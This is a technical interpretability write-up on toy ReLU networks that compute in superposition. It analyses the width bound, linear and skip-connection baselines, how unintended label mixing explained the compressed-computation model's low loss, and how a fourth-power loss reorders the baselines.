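The first step of the proof fails when the outputs have a nonlinearity, because they no longer have to lie in an m-dimensional subspace. In the triangle, with a factor of 1, the active feature's output is 1 and the other two are −½. A ReLU on each output turns the negative values into zeros, so the lowest error falls from ⅓ to zero. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent features stored in one dimension with opposite signs. With output ReLUs, the total error is 2p², because the outputs are wrong only when both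 features are active. Dropping one feature gives an error of p, which is 25 times as large at p = 0.02.

Elhage and colleagues explain that their linear model never stored more features than it had dimensions because, without an output ReLU, the benefit of representing another feature never outweighs the interference it causes. Their absolute-value networks had output ReLUs, so the width bound does not apply to them. It also does not apply to networks with a trainable skip connection, because the connection adds directions that do not come from the neurons.

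The second step relies on squared distance, so it no longer holds if the loss changes. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, for example, uses a loss that mainly measures how well the active features are reconstructed and gives little weight to cross-talk. Under the fourth-power loss, dedicated neurons are no longer optimal.

The choice of loss can reverse which of two networks looks better. In the task of Hänni and colleagues, with 100 yes/no features, 4,950 pairwise ANDs and exactly two active features, one output should be 1 and the rest 0. A network that always outputs zero has a total squared error of 1, while one that is off by 0.1 on every output has an error of 49.5, even though rounding its outputs gives the right answer for every pair. A commenter on the post by Jai and colleagues said that computation in superposition is mainly about keeping worst-case noise small while doing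 many things at low precision, and so doubted that squared error on many continuous labels would produce it.

The bound holds but is useless for tasks with few outputs. Suppose the network must add up the 100 ReLUs into ten totals of ten features each. The targets have only ten dimensions, so the bound for 50 neurons is zero, even though 50 neurons cannot compute all 100 ReLUs exactly. A low loss proves little here, because a single neuron that reads the sum of a total's ten features gives the exact total whenever only one of those features is active.

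When each function needs more than one neuron, a network that dedicates each neuron to a single function has a loss above the lower bound. For example, an absolute value takes two neurons, so 50 neurons can compute 25 of 100 absolute values exactly. For sparse inputs, this gives a loss per active feature of 0.25, while the bound is about 0.167. The bound does not show whether sharing neurons between functions could achieve a loss between these two values.

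Dedicated neurons also have a higher error than the bound when targets are correlated. Suppose two features are always active together, with independent values, and the network has one neuron for both. As calculated earlier, dropping one feature gives an error of 8/48 and sharing the neuron gives 7/48, but the bound without an output constant is 5/48. To reach the bound, the neuron would have to compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which a single ReLU of x₁ and x₂ can't do when their signs differ.

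Elhage and colleagues saw networks use such correlations. A network with room for only one of two correlated features stored their sum. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, note that most research on superposition has assumed sparse, uncorrelated features. As Shi and colleagues describe their results, correlated features can help reconstruct one another. A network can therefore beat the dedicated baseline on correlated targets by storing what the targets have in common, without computing more functions than it has neurons.

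## The best linear map

A network can lower its loss on the ReLU task without computing any ReLUs. If every output is half of its own input, each output rises with its feature, all 100 features have the same error, and no feature affects another feature's output. The squared error is half that of a network that always outputs zero. A reader who saw only the loss and that it was spread evenly across features could mistake this for superposition, so the reference solutions should include the linear baseline, the least-squares linear map from inputs to targets.

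### The linear half of a ReLU

Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and |x| is uncorrelated with x when positive and negative values are equally likely, the best slope is

E[x ReLU(x)] / E[x²] = (p/6) / (p/3) = 1/2

The other 99 features are independent of x and average zero, so they don't help predict its ReLU. The remaining error is |x|/2. Its mean square is p × ¼ × ⅓ = p/12, so the loss per active feature is 1/12, or 0.0833.

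Fifty dedicated neurons happen to have the same loss as the linear map. The linear map removes half of the zero-output loss for any symmetric distribution of feature values, while dedicated neurons remove a fraction m/n, which is half here. With 80 neurons, the dedicated solution would have a loss of 0.033, while the linear map's loss would still be 0.0833. Adding a constant to each output lowers the linear map's loss to 1/12 − p/16, which is 0.0827 at p = 0.01 but only 0.021 when every feature is always active (p = 1).

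Setting a feature to −1 distinguishes a linear response from a weakened ReLU, because the linear map outputs −0.5 and the ReLU outputs 0. When the feature is 1, both give a positive output that is too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied a single feature in their network trained with the fourth-power loss, and the output followed a ReLU with a slope of about 0.81 on the positive side, a curve that a linear map would not produce.

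The figure of 0.0833 assumes that the map has full rank, meaning that it passes on all 100 independent directions of the input. A map B of lower rank has an additional error of (p/3)‖B − I/2‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. If B has rank r, this is at least p/12 for each of the n − r missing directions. The best possible loss is therefore

L/p = 1/6 − r/(12n)

### What a linear map costs in neurons

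A ReLU neuron without a bias is not linear, but two of them can pass on one linear direction u:

u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)

Fifty neurons therefore implement a linear map of rank 25, with a loss of about 0.146, only 12.5% below the loss from outputting zero. Per neuron, the linear map reduces the loss a quarter as much as a dedicated solution. If u is a single feature x, the first neuron of the pair already computes the exact target, ReLU(x), and the second neuron only makes the result worse.

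Biases halve the number of neurons that a linear map needs. A neuron with a bias of 1 outputs ReLU(x + 1) = x + 1 for every x between −1 and 1, and an output bias can remove the unwanted constant. Fifty such neurons can therefore implement a linear map of rank 50, which has a loss of about 0.125. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with hidden-layer biases learned this method in a storage task. Training made the biases positive, so the neurons behaved linearly. Features that are never negative don't need a bias, because a ReLU with positive weights passes them through unchanged.

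For a bias-free network with one hidden layer, the linear part can be read directly from the weights. Applying ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 to every neuron gives

W_out ReLU(W_in x) = ½ W_out W_in x + ½ W_out |W_in x|

The target, ReLU(x), is the sum of x/2, which changes sign when x does, and |x|/2, which does not. The network's output can be split in the same way. If x and −x are equally likely, the squared error is the sum of a linear error, from the parts that change sign, and a nonlinear error, from the parts that don't. For a network that outputs zero, each error is 1/12 per active feature. Fifty dedicated neurons halve both, to 1/24. A purely linear map can reduce the linear error, but its nonlinear error stays at 1/12.

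Averaging a trained network's outputs on x and −x gives its nonlinear part, which can be compared with |x|/2. If the error is close to 1/12, the network has gained almost nothing from computing ReLUs. The mixing matrix in the compressed-computation labels affects only the linear part of the target, so this measurement also separates the matrix's effect from that of the ReLUs.

### Adding a trainable skip connection

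A trainable skip connection can supply a full-rank linear map without using any neurons. The best simple solution then combines two methods. Fifty dedicated neurons compute 50 ReLUs exactly, and the skip connection outputs x/2 for each of the other 50 features. These cost 1/12 each instead of 1/6, so the loss is

L/p = (1 − m/n)/12 = 1/24 ≈ 0.042

No neuron is used for more than one feature, yet the loss is half the usual dedicated-neuron figure. A researcher who added a trainable skip connection and kept 0.0833 as the baseline would see a large improvement and could easily attribute it to superposition.

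The width bound does not cover this network, but its proof applies once the best linear fit is subtracted from the targets. This leaves |x|/2 for each feature, and the lowest possible loss is (1 − m/n)(1/12 − p/16). At p = 0.01 this is 0.0414, less than 1% below the simple solution's loss, so a superposed solution with the same skip connection could do only slightly better.

In the compressed-computation model, as Bhagat and colleagues describe it, the skip connection is fixed and, on clean labels, supplies only the extra x in the target. That would change if training could adjust even a single scale factor, 1 + t, for the whole connection. A dropped feature would then add a loss of (1 − t)²/6 from positive values and t²/6 from negative ones. A served feature would add only the t²/6, because its neuron can correct the error on positive values. The average of the dropped and served losses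 is lowest at t = 1/3, where it is 1/18, or 0.056. The model's reported loss of about 0.06 would not beat that baseline.

These are the losses for 100 features and 50 neurons when p is very small:

| Solution | Loss per active feature |
|---|---|
| Output zero | 0.167 |
| Linear map from 50 neurons without biases (rank 25) | 0.146 |
| Linear map from 50 neurons with biases (rank 50) | 0.125 |
| Full-rank linear map, no neurons | 0.083 |
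| 50 dedicated neurons | 0.083 |
| 50 dedicated neurons and a skip connection with one trainable scale | 0.056 |
| 50 dedicated neurons and a fully trainable skip connection | 0.042 |

All these values are for squared error. The fourth-power loss breaks the tie between the full-rank linear map and dedicated neurons.

Researchers have also used skip connections to save neurons in work on language models. A transcoder is a wide network, with only a few neurons active at a time, that learns to imitate one layer of a language model. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) added a trainable affine skip connection (a linear map plus a constant) to transcoders, then used them to replace layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. With 32 active neurons, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.73% with the skip connection and by 1.23%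 without it. They believe the connection prevents neurons from being used redundantly to reproduce a linear map, but they left a comparison with the best affine fit to future work.

### The same baseline for logical AND

How much a linear map can explain depends on the function. Take two independent bits a and b, each equal to 1 with probability p, and the target a AND b, which is the product ab. The least-squares slope for each bit is

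Cov(ab, a) / Var(a) = p²(1 − p) / (p(1 − p)) = p

so the best affine predictor is p(a + b) − p². It explains a variance of 2p³(1 − p), while the target's variance is p²(1 − p²). The ratio of these is R², the share of the variance explained:

R² = 2p/(1 + p)

| p | AND: share explained by the affine fit | ReLU: share explained by the affine fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 52% |
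| 0.5 | 67% | 62% |

For sparse bits, the linear fit is hardly better than a constant. Knowing that one bit is active barely helps predict the AND, because the other bit is usually 0. For a ReLU, by contrast, the sign and size of x help predict the output however rarely x is active.

The choice of score matters as much as the sparsity. If an experiment rounds the outputs and counts correct answers, a linear map gets every answer right at every p, because a + b exceeds 1.5 only when both bits are 1. Worst-case error is a stricter test, but it needs a tight tolerance. The affine function (a + b)/2 − ¼ is within ¼ of the correct output on every input, and x/2 + ¼ approximates a ReLU on [−1, 1] equally well. The worst-case criterion of Hänni and colleagues therefore rules out affine solutions only if its tolerance is at most ¼.

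Reweighting the loss can also make the linear baseline much stronger. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to output the AND of every pair of 100 bits, with a fixed number of bits active in each input. Because nearly all pairs contain two zeros, Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active bits counted equally. Under this weighting, predicting the AND of bits a and b as c(a + b) gives a loss proportional to c² + (1 − 2c)². The loss is smallest at c = 0.4, where it is 80% lower than the loss from always outputting zero. The unweighted fit at p = 0.02 explains only 4% of the variance.

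Some of the trained networks found this solution. Newgas reports that networks trained with ten or more active bits, especially those with no more neurons than inputs, either output roughly 0.4(a + b) or had input weights that stayed near their starting values. With fewer active bits, the networks learned a nonlinear circuit in which every neuron contributed to every output. The weighted loss of 0.4(a + b) does not depend on how many bits are active, but Newgas estimates that the nonlinear circuit's noise variance grows with the square of that number. This would explain why the linear solution appeared when many bits were active.

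### Linear models as a contrast for storage

In the storage task that Elhage and colleagues used in 2022, the network only had to reproduce its features. A full-rank linear map would have done this perfectly, so the narrow hidden layer was the only obstacle. Their linear model never kept more features than it had dimensions and, when trained well, reached the same solution at every level of sparsity. Only the solutions of the networks with output ReLUs changed with sparsity, so the comparison isolated the effect of the ReLU.

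This contrast was less useful once the network had a ReLU in its hidden layer. The networks used the nonlinearity only where necessary, which Elhage and colleagues considered a significant weakness of the task. They then chose the absolute value as the target, with inputs between −1 and 1. Because |x| is uncorrelated with x, the best linear fit has zero slope. A linear map therefore does no better than a constant at any sparsity, and a network gains nothing by passing its inputs through.

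Shi and colleagues also calculate how much a linear decoder can recover in their example of two features stored in one dimension with opposite signs. For independent bits a and b, that dimension holds h = a − b. If each bit has variance v, then h has variance 2v, and its covariance with a is v. The best affine estimate of a from h therefore has

R² = v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2

The same holds for b, and making the bits sparser does not help. With the output ReLUs described earlier, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or 98% at p = 0.02. Above p = 1/3, however, both bits are active so often that the linear decoder has a lower error than the ReLU decoder.

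A dedicated solution again ties with the cap of 1/2. It stores only a and outputs the average for b, which gives R² values of 1 and 0 and the same total error as an R² of 1/2 on both bits. Scoring 1/2 on both bits is therefore no evidence that storing two bits in one dimension works better than storing one.

### Judging the strength of a linear baseline

The linear baseline is strong when the target is correlated with the inputs and the architecture can easily represent linear directions through skip connections, biases or non-negative inputs. It is weak under squared error on the ReLU task with 50 bias-free neurons and no skip connection, because those neurons can only produce a linear map of rank 25 or less. It is also weak for absolute values, and for the AND of sparse bits under unweighted squared error.

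For other tasks, the fit is easy to calculate. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, use the standard least-squares formulas for the best affine approximation of a function f:

slope = Cov(x)⁻¹ Cov(f(x), x)

intercept = E[f(x)] − slopeᵀ E[x]

When f is the targets, the best linear map gives the full-rank baseline. It can also be fitted to a trained network's outputs to show how much of the network's behavior is linear. Belrose and Rigg did this throughout the training of a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits. The share of variance that the linear fit did not explain rose sharply after 500 to 1,000 steps, as the network came to rely on more complex functions.

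Their closed-form results assume that inputs follow a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, which is a bad approximation for sparse features. If a Gaussian with the same variance replaced the toy inputs, the slope for a ReLU would still be 1/2, but the predicted loss of the affine fit would be 0.030 per active feature, compared with a true value of 0.083 at p = 0.01. The covariances should therefore come from the actual input distribution or a large sample of it.

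Linear maps can be strong competitors in language models as well. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) fitted an affine map to each tested MLP layer, the part of a language model that contains its ReLU-like neurons, and replaced one layer at a time. It then measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text. In GPT-2 Large, the rise ranged from 0.38% to 3.7% across all 36 layers. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest rise was 1.9%, but replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%. Where an affine map raises perplexity only slightly, a small rise is weak evidence for any account of what the layer's neurons compute, unless that account is compared with an affine map for the same layer. These layers may still compute nonlinear functions, since the rest of the model stays intact and a skip connection carries information past the replaced layer.

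## Solutions that exploit noise in the labels

If the labels contain an unintended linear term, a network can lower its loss by fitting that term. The compressed-computation model did this. Its 50 neurons reached a loss of about 0.06 per active feature, although no network of that width can get below about 0.083 on clean labels.

### An unintended term in the target

In the compressed-computation model, the 100 random feature directions overlap slightly. The skip connection therefore carries each active feature x_i to output i, but also adds a small multiple of it to the other 99 outputs.

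Braun and colleagues checked for cross-talk by setting one feature to 1 and examining the outputs of the others. They found that most of the disturbance came from the neurons and not from the skip connection, though this would not have been true in a space of only 100 dimensions. The check measured the size of the skip connection's cross-talk, not its effect on the loss. Each leak is only about 3% of the active feature's value, but there are 99 of them. Together they have a mean square of 0.033 per active feature, which is 40% of the 0.0833 error that 50 dedicated neurons leave on clean labels.

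Bhagat and colleagues worked out what this does to the task. The error is the target minus the network's output:

error = x + ReLU(x) − W_EᵀW_E x − W_EᵀW_out ReLU(W_in W_E x)

Training changes only W_in and W_out, so everything else can count as part of the target. Collecting the fixed terms gives

error = ReLU(x) + (I − W_EᵀW_E)x − V_out ReLU(V_in x)

where V_in = W_in W_E and V_out = W_EᵀW_out. This is the error of a plain network, with no embedding or skip connection, on the labels ReLU(x) + Mx. The mixing matrix M = I − W_EᵀW_E has zeros on its diagonal, because every feature direction has length 1. Its other entries are the overlaps between directions with their signs reversed. The equivalence is exact because the 100 random directions are linearly independent, so V_in and V_out can take any values that the weights of a plain network can.

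"Noise" is a slightly misleading name for Mx, because the matrix M is random but stays fixed throughout training. Mx is therefore an exact linear function of the input, which a network can learn. Noise drawn separately for each input would add the same amount to every solution's loss.

In the blog-post version of their work, Bhagat and colleagues attribute to Braun and colleagues the more benign explanation that the skip connection was necessary for training to succeed but did not cause the low loss. This was a reasonable hypothesis, since changing an architecture often makes a good solution easier to find. It can be tested by removing the mixing from a network that was trained with it. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay low.

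### Changing the mixing matrix

Bhagat and colleagues trained the plain network on labels with four kinds of M:

- the matrix produced by a random embedding, as in the original model,
- a fully random matrix with independent, normally distributed entries,
- a symmetric random matrix, made by generating one half and mirroring it,
- zero, which gives clean labels.

With the embedding's matrix, the plain network reproduced the original results. It responded about equally to all features, used several neurons for each, and had a loss below 0.0833 on sparse inputs. Both kinds of random matrix gave a similar pattern, and the symmetric one matched the embedding's results almost exactly. With M = 0, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. In this comparison, Bhagat and colleagues chose the scale of the random matrices that gave the lowest loss, so the curves show the most favorable amount of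 mixing.

They then trained a separate network for each amount of random mixing in the labels, with standard deviations σ from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell almost linearly at first, was lowest near σ = 0.03, and then rose again. If the neurons were computing 100 ReLUs well and the mixing were a nuisance, more mixing should have raised the loss from the start.

To test the hypothesis about training, they took a network trained on mixed labels and continued training it on clean ones. Its loss immediately rose to 0.0833 or above, so the low loss depended on the mixed labels and did not carry over to the clean task.

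The experiments also explain why Braun and colleagues suspected that sparsity mattered little to their solution. According to Bhagat and colleagues, Braun's group had tested each network only at the feature probability it was trained on. Networks trained at p of about 0.05 or less found a different type of solution from the dedicated one that appears on dense inputs. Each type beat 0.0833 in its own range of p, so a plot with one point per network made the two types look like a single solution that worked at every sparsity.

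### Why mixing makes the task easier

A network does better when it has to correct the skip connection's leaks as well as compute ReLUs. A commenter on the post by Bhagat and colleagues called this result fun and initially counterintuitive. A small example shows why it happens.

Suppose there are two features and one neuron, and the feature directions have an overlap of −0.3. When feature 1 is 1, the skip connection adds −0.3 to output 2, so the neuron should add +0.3 there to cancel it. The neuron's target is (1, 0.3) when feature 1 is active and (0.3, 1) when feature 2 is active. With clean labels, the targets would be (1, 0) and (0, 1).

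A shared neuron gives the same output for both features. On clean labels, its best output is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5 for each feature. On the mixed labels, its best output is (0.65, 0.65), and the squared error falls to 0.245 for each feature because part of the neuron's cross-talk, which is all error on clean labels, now matches the labels.

The mixing doesn't help a dedicated neuron. It can get feature 1 exactly right, but the loss from dropping feature 2 rises from 1 to 1.09. Negative inputs add the same loss in both cases. If a feature is −1, its ReLU is zero, but the mixing still makes the target at the other output −0.3. A neuron with positive input weights outputs zero, which adds a loss of 0.09 per feature.

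| Total squared error over inputs of 1 and −1 for each feature | Clean labels | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron dedicated to one feature | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| Neuron shared by both features | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With clean labels, sharing this neuron and dedicating it are tied, as described earlier, and mixing breaks the tie in favor of sharing. If the overlap were +0.3, the mixing entries would be −0.3 and sharing would be worse than dedicating. A network therefore benefits from grouping features whose mixing entries are mostly positive. With 100 features and a random M, each feature has many such partners.

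In the real model the entries are ten times smaller, so a single pair gains only about 6%. The gain comes from larger groups, in which many small entries add up. The eigenvalues of M measure this accumulated effect. For a symmetric random matrix with σ = 0.03 and 100 features, they range from about −0.6 to 0.6.

### The width bound on mixed labels

The width bound is the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of the targets' second-moment matrix, so we can also calculate it for mixed labels. Suppose M is symmetric and exactly one feature is active, with a value uniform on [−1, 1].

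1. If feature j is active with value x, the target is ReLU(x) at position j plus x times column j of M.
2. The averages of ReLU(x)², x ReLU(x) and x² are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. On the scale of L/p, the second-moment matrix is therefore (I + M + Mᵀ + 2MMᵀ)/(6n).
3. An eigenvalue μ of M becomes (1 + 2μ + 2μ²)/(6n).
4. With 50 neurons for 100 features, the bound adds up the 50 smallest of these. For σ up to 0.05, they belong to the negative half of M's eigenvalues.
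5. The semicircle law says how the eigenvalues of a large symmetric random matrix are distributed. With s = σ√n = 10σ, they lie between −2s and 2s, their average distance from zero is 0.849s, and their mean square is s².

The result is

L/p ≥ (1/6)(1/2 − 0.849s + s²)

When s = 0, the bound equals the clean-label value of 0.0833. The term −0.849s is the reduction from choosing which 50 directions to represent, and s² is the increase from mixing that falls outside them. Replacing exactly one active feature with independent features at p = 0.01 changes the bound by only about 0.0003.

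A ReLU network probably can't reach this bound, because it would have to fit the mixing on negative inputs as well as positive ones. If W_in has no negative weights, a single negative feature activates no neurons and the output is zero. The lowest possible loss for such a network is

(1/6)(1/2 − 0.849s + 1.5s²)

which has its minimum of 0.063 at σ = 0.028. Both the position and the depth of this minimum are close to what Bhagat and colleagues measured.

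The table compares these limits with 50 dedicated neurons. Each dedicated neuron reads one feature but may write to all outputs, so it also fits the mixing caused by positive values of its own feature. This gives a loss of 1/12 + s²/4.

| σ | Width bound | Limit without negative input weights | 50 dedicated neurons, outputs refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.086 |
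| 0.02 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.093 |
| 0.03 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.106 |
| 0.04 | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.123 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.146 |

The dedicated baseline gets worse as the mixing grows. For the embedding's own matrix, it is about 0.108 instead of the 0.0833 plotted by Bhagat and colleagues. A researcher who corrected only this baseline would have found that the trained network beat it by a wider margin, and might have become more confident that the network computes in superposition.

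Pair-sharing has the same loss as the refitted dedicated neurons if the pairs are chosen without regard to the mixing matrix M. So does any other arrangement with non-negative input weights that span 50 dimensions and are unrelated to M. The linear baseline has a higher loss, about 0.130 at σ = 0.03, because 50 bias-free neurons can supply only a rank-25 linear map. Only a solution designed around M gets below 0.0833.

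The eigenvalues of the embedding's matrix have a slightly lopsided distribution that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes overlaps between random vectors. This gives a width bound of 0.057 and a limit of 0.065 without negative input weights. The reported loss of about 0.06 is between these values, so the mixing is enough to explain it.

The width of the embedding space sets the amount of mixing, since σ is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. For 1,000 dimensions, σ is 0.032, close to the best value. Bhagat and colleagues call this a coincidence and say the number of dimensions was chosen for unrelated reasons. But one reason Braun and colleagues gave for the choice was that the network outperformed the dedicated baseline at that size. Choosing a size for that reason favors a helpful amount of noise.

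The formulas also predict that in a space of 10,000 dimensions, the skip connection would leak less, but the limit without negative input weights would rise to 0.072. Somewhere below 400 dimensions, the mixing would become strong enough to push this limit above 0.0833. If the advantage came from computing ReLUs in superposition, a cleaner embedding should not make it smaller.

### Traces of the mixing matrix in the weights

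A low loss on mixed labels shows that a network can benefit from M. To see whether the trained network does benefit from it, Bhagat and colleagues also looked for M in the weights.

They compared the directions that each neuron reads from and writes to with the eigenvectors of M. Both lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace of the positive eigenvalues. The match was slightly better with the top 50 singular vectors of I + M. They then multiplied each of these vectors by W_out W_in, which is the network without its ReLUs, and measured how well its direction was preserved. About 50 vectors kept their direction well, and preservation dropped sharply after that.

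Which 50 directions survive is informative, but the drop itself is not, because the product of weights from 50 neurons has a rank of at most 50 whatever the labels are. Squared error does not favor any 50-dimensional subspace over another when the labels are clean and one feature is active. With mixed labels, the width bound selects the directions with the largest eigenvalues of M, and the trained network represents those directions.

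The entries of W_out W_in also correlated strongly with those of M, with the diagonal entries shifted upward by a constant. Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain this relationship, but part of it follows from the calculation above. The best rank-50 product for positive inputs is the projection of I + M onto its top 50 directions. For the embedding's matrix, the diagonal entries of this projection average 0.63.

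That number matches the response of about 0.6 that the original model's neurons gave to a feature set to 1. A network that computed 100 ReLUs inaccurately could produce this response, but so could one that fits I + M as well as 50 dimensions allow. On clean labels, the same kind of projection would average 0.5.

### A baseline built from the mixing matrix

The trained input weights were mostly non-negative, which suggested a way to construct a network without training it on the task. Semi-non-negative matrix factorization approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, one of which has no negative entries. Bhagat and colleagues used the non-negative factor as W_in and the other as W_out.

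Their paper describes this as a factorization of M, while the post also describes it as a factorization of I + M. The second description fits the task better. If one feature is active and W_in has no negative weights, the loss is exactly

L/p = (‖I + M − W_out W_in‖² + ‖M‖²)/(6n)

The second term doesn't depend on the weights, so minimizing the loss means finding the best factorization of I + M. The identity matrix I represents the positive half of the ReLUs. A least-squares factorization of M alone would omit I and could not bring the loss below 0.0833.

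The factorized network beat 0.0833 for a range of σ, and its loss had the same U-shaped curve as the trained networks' loss. However, its loss was higher and the range was narrower. Its weights were also less sparse than the trained ones, and their correlation with M looked completely different.

The remaining gap in loss may have simpler explanations than computation that the factorization misses. Factorization algorithms can get stuck in suboptimal solutions, so better starting values might close part of the gap. The trained network also has some negative input weights, which let it respond to negative features and fit part of the mixing there. The width bound allows an improvement of up to 0.007 from this at σ = 0.03. A stronger baseline would take the best of many factorizations and then adjust W_out by least squares on the actual data.

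The factorized network shows that a network can get a loss below 0.0833 on these labels by approximating one linear map and outputting zero for negative inputs. Unlike most reference solutions, it shares neurons among features, so it isn't evidence that the trained network keeps its functions on separate neurons. On clean labels, the ideal version of this solution at σ = 0.03 has a loss of about 0.091, which is worse than the loss with 50 dedicated neurons. This is consistent with the jump in loss when Bhagat and colleagues switched their trained network to clean labels.

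### How strong the evidence is

The experiments show where the low loss came from, but they are weaker evidence about whether neurons shared work on the ReLUs. Because of the width bound, the failure of the clean-label network and the jump after the switch to clean labels would have happened even if the networks had computed in superposition.

Per-feature errors can show what happens on clean labels. With clean labels and squared error, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the dedicated solution in all ten of their training runs. They found it again when they kept the embedding and removed only the skip connection. The embedding alone therefore doesn't cause the mixing, which appears only when the skip connection carries the input through the embedding.

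There is less evidence on mixed labels. Shi and colleagues point out that Bhagat and colleagues' curves come from single runs, without reported seeds or error bars. This is not a serious problem for the main effect, since the difference between 0.06 and 0.083 is large and appears with several kinds of matrix. It matters more for fine distinctions, such as whether the embedding's matrix allows a slightly lower loss than a symmetric random one, because the calculated limits for the two differ by less than 0.002.

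Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers on the model, so the later two, which correct the first, are not independent of it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) provide some outside evidence in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. They trained 400 small networks and measured the cross-talk that remains when the best linear readout recovers each feature, as a multiple of the lowest possible amount. Networks trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum, because the hidden layer represented some features far more weakly than others. Dedicated neurons would produce this kind of imbalance. The comparison does not involve a mixing matrix, so it supports the clean-label result but not the explanation of the original model.

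Bhagat and colleagues also leave the mechanism partly open, so the "probably" in their title is appropriate. One open question is why reducing the rank of M raised the loss in some of their settings and lowered it in others. The formulas suggest one reason. Removing negative eigenvalues takes away directions that a network can ignore with little increase in loss, while removing positive ones reduces the mixing that a silent network fails to reproduce on negative inputs.

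### Checking the labels of a new experiment

The mistake was easy to make because the stated target, x + ReLU(x), was correct. The extra term appeared only after subtracting what the fixed parts of the network contributed. The same check works for any toy model:

1. Write out the network's output and move every term without trainable weights to the side of the target. What remains is the function that the neurons have to fit. If it differs from the intended function, measure the difference on the actual data.
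2. Calculate the width bound from the second-moment matrix of these labels. If it is well below the bound for clean labels, a low loss may come from the labels. In the compressed-computation model, the bound falls from 0.083 to 0.057.
3. Recalculate every baseline on the same labels, refitting its output weights. Include one that is designed around the unintended term, because the usual baselines can get worse while the trained network gets better.
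4. Remove the unintended term and train again with everything else unchanged. In the compressed-computation model, this can mean dropping the skip connection or choosing feature directions that are exactly at right angles, for which 1,000 dimensions leave ample room.
5. Test each trained network at several feature probabilities, and repeat the training with several seeds.

Varying the size of a linear term can help show whether it matters, as the sweep over σ did, but varying its symmetry is a sharper test. To first order, only the symmetric part of M lowers the width bound, so a fully random matrix gives about 70% of the initial gain of a symmetric one with entries of the same size. If M is antisymmetric (M_ij = −M_ji), M + Mᵀ is zero and the bound with one active feature never falls below 0.0833. Labels mixed with an antisymmetric matrix contain just as much unintended signal, but a network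 can't use it to beat the clean-label baseline.

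## How the choice of loss changes which baseline is strongest

With clean labels and squared error, the width bound means that a 50-neuron network can do almost no better than 50 dedicated neurons, even if it shares its neurons. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore kept the task but changed the loss to the mean fourth power of the error, or L4, which penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. An error of 1 on one output adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.1 on 100 outputs under squared error, but as much as errors of 0.1 on 10,000 outputs under L4.

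The new loss also changes the score of every simple solution, but not all by the same factor. Dedicated neurons, which are nearly optimal under squared error, become one of the weaker baselines.

### Training with higher exponents

The network had no skip connection, so the labels were exactly ReLU(x). Each feature was active with probability 0.02. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained it for 100,000 steps on batches of 8,192 inputs, and repeated the training with the error raised to the powers 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

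The exponent 2 gave the dedicated solution. Every higher exponent gave a network that computed all 100 features about equally well. For the exponent 4, they compared the trained network with three references and expressed each loss as a multiple of the trained network's loss:

- 50 dedicated neurons: about 28 times
- dedicated neurons with an imitated constant on the dropped outputs: about 26 times
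- a random network: about 56 times

They also confirmed that the original model's problem did not return when they put the random 1,000-dimensional embedding back, still without the skip connection. Training found the same kind of solution. Replacing the readout of that embedding with an exact inverse, which removes the overlap between feature directions, changed the loss by less than 1%, so the network's low loss does not depend on that overlap.

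They infer from the clean labels that any substantial improvement over the dedicated baseline must come from superposition. That would be right under squared error, where no substantial improvement is possible, but it is wrong under L4, because solutions without superposition can beat the dedicated baseline by a factor of four.

### The simple solutions under L4

The calculation is the same as for squared error, with a different power. Suppose one feature is active, with a value x between −1 and 1. Ignoring it costs ReLU(x)⁴, which averages

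½ ∫₀¹ x⁴ dx = 1/10

A network that outputs zero therefore has an L4 loss of 0.1 per active feature, and 50 dedicated neurons have half of that, 0.05.

In the pair-sharing baseline, each neuron adds two features and sends half of the sum to each output. A positive x produces an error of x/2 in each output. The squared errors add up to x²/2, but the fourth powers add up to x⁴/8. The fourth-power loss is therefore 0.1/8 = 0.0125, a quarter of the loss with dedicated neurons.

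The tie between dedicating and sharing a neuron has disappeared. Earlier, a neuron with weights cos θ and sin θ led from one solution to the other without any change in squared error. Under L4, the errors for its two features add up to

(1 − ½ sin² 2θ)² x⁴

This falls steadily from x⁴ at 0°, where the neuron serves one feature, to x⁴/4 at 45°, where it serves both equally.

A linear map also benefits. At full rank, it outputs x/2 for every feature and is wrong by |x|/2 whether x is positive or negative, so its loss is again 0.0125. Fifty neurons without biases can implement only a linear map of rank 25. If the map uses 25 random directions, with each row scaled so that all features get the same response, the best response is about 0.46x and the loss is about 0.016. Most of that loss comes from error in the active feature's own output, and about a fifth from cross-talk.

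Switching from squared error to L4 loss reverses the order of two baselines. The rank-25 linear map is much worse than dedicated neurons under squared error (0.146 against 0.083), but its L4 loss is a third of theirs. The map has different weights in the two comparisons because it is tuned separately to each loss. The version tuned to L4 would have a squared error of about 0.31, nearly twice that of a network that always outputs zero.

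The table gives losses per active feature for 100 features and 50 neurons. The last column accounts for inputs with several active features, and its value for the linear map is approximate.

| Solution | Squared error | L4, one active feature | L4, p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output zero | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 dedicated neurons | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Linear map of rank 25 | 0.146 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
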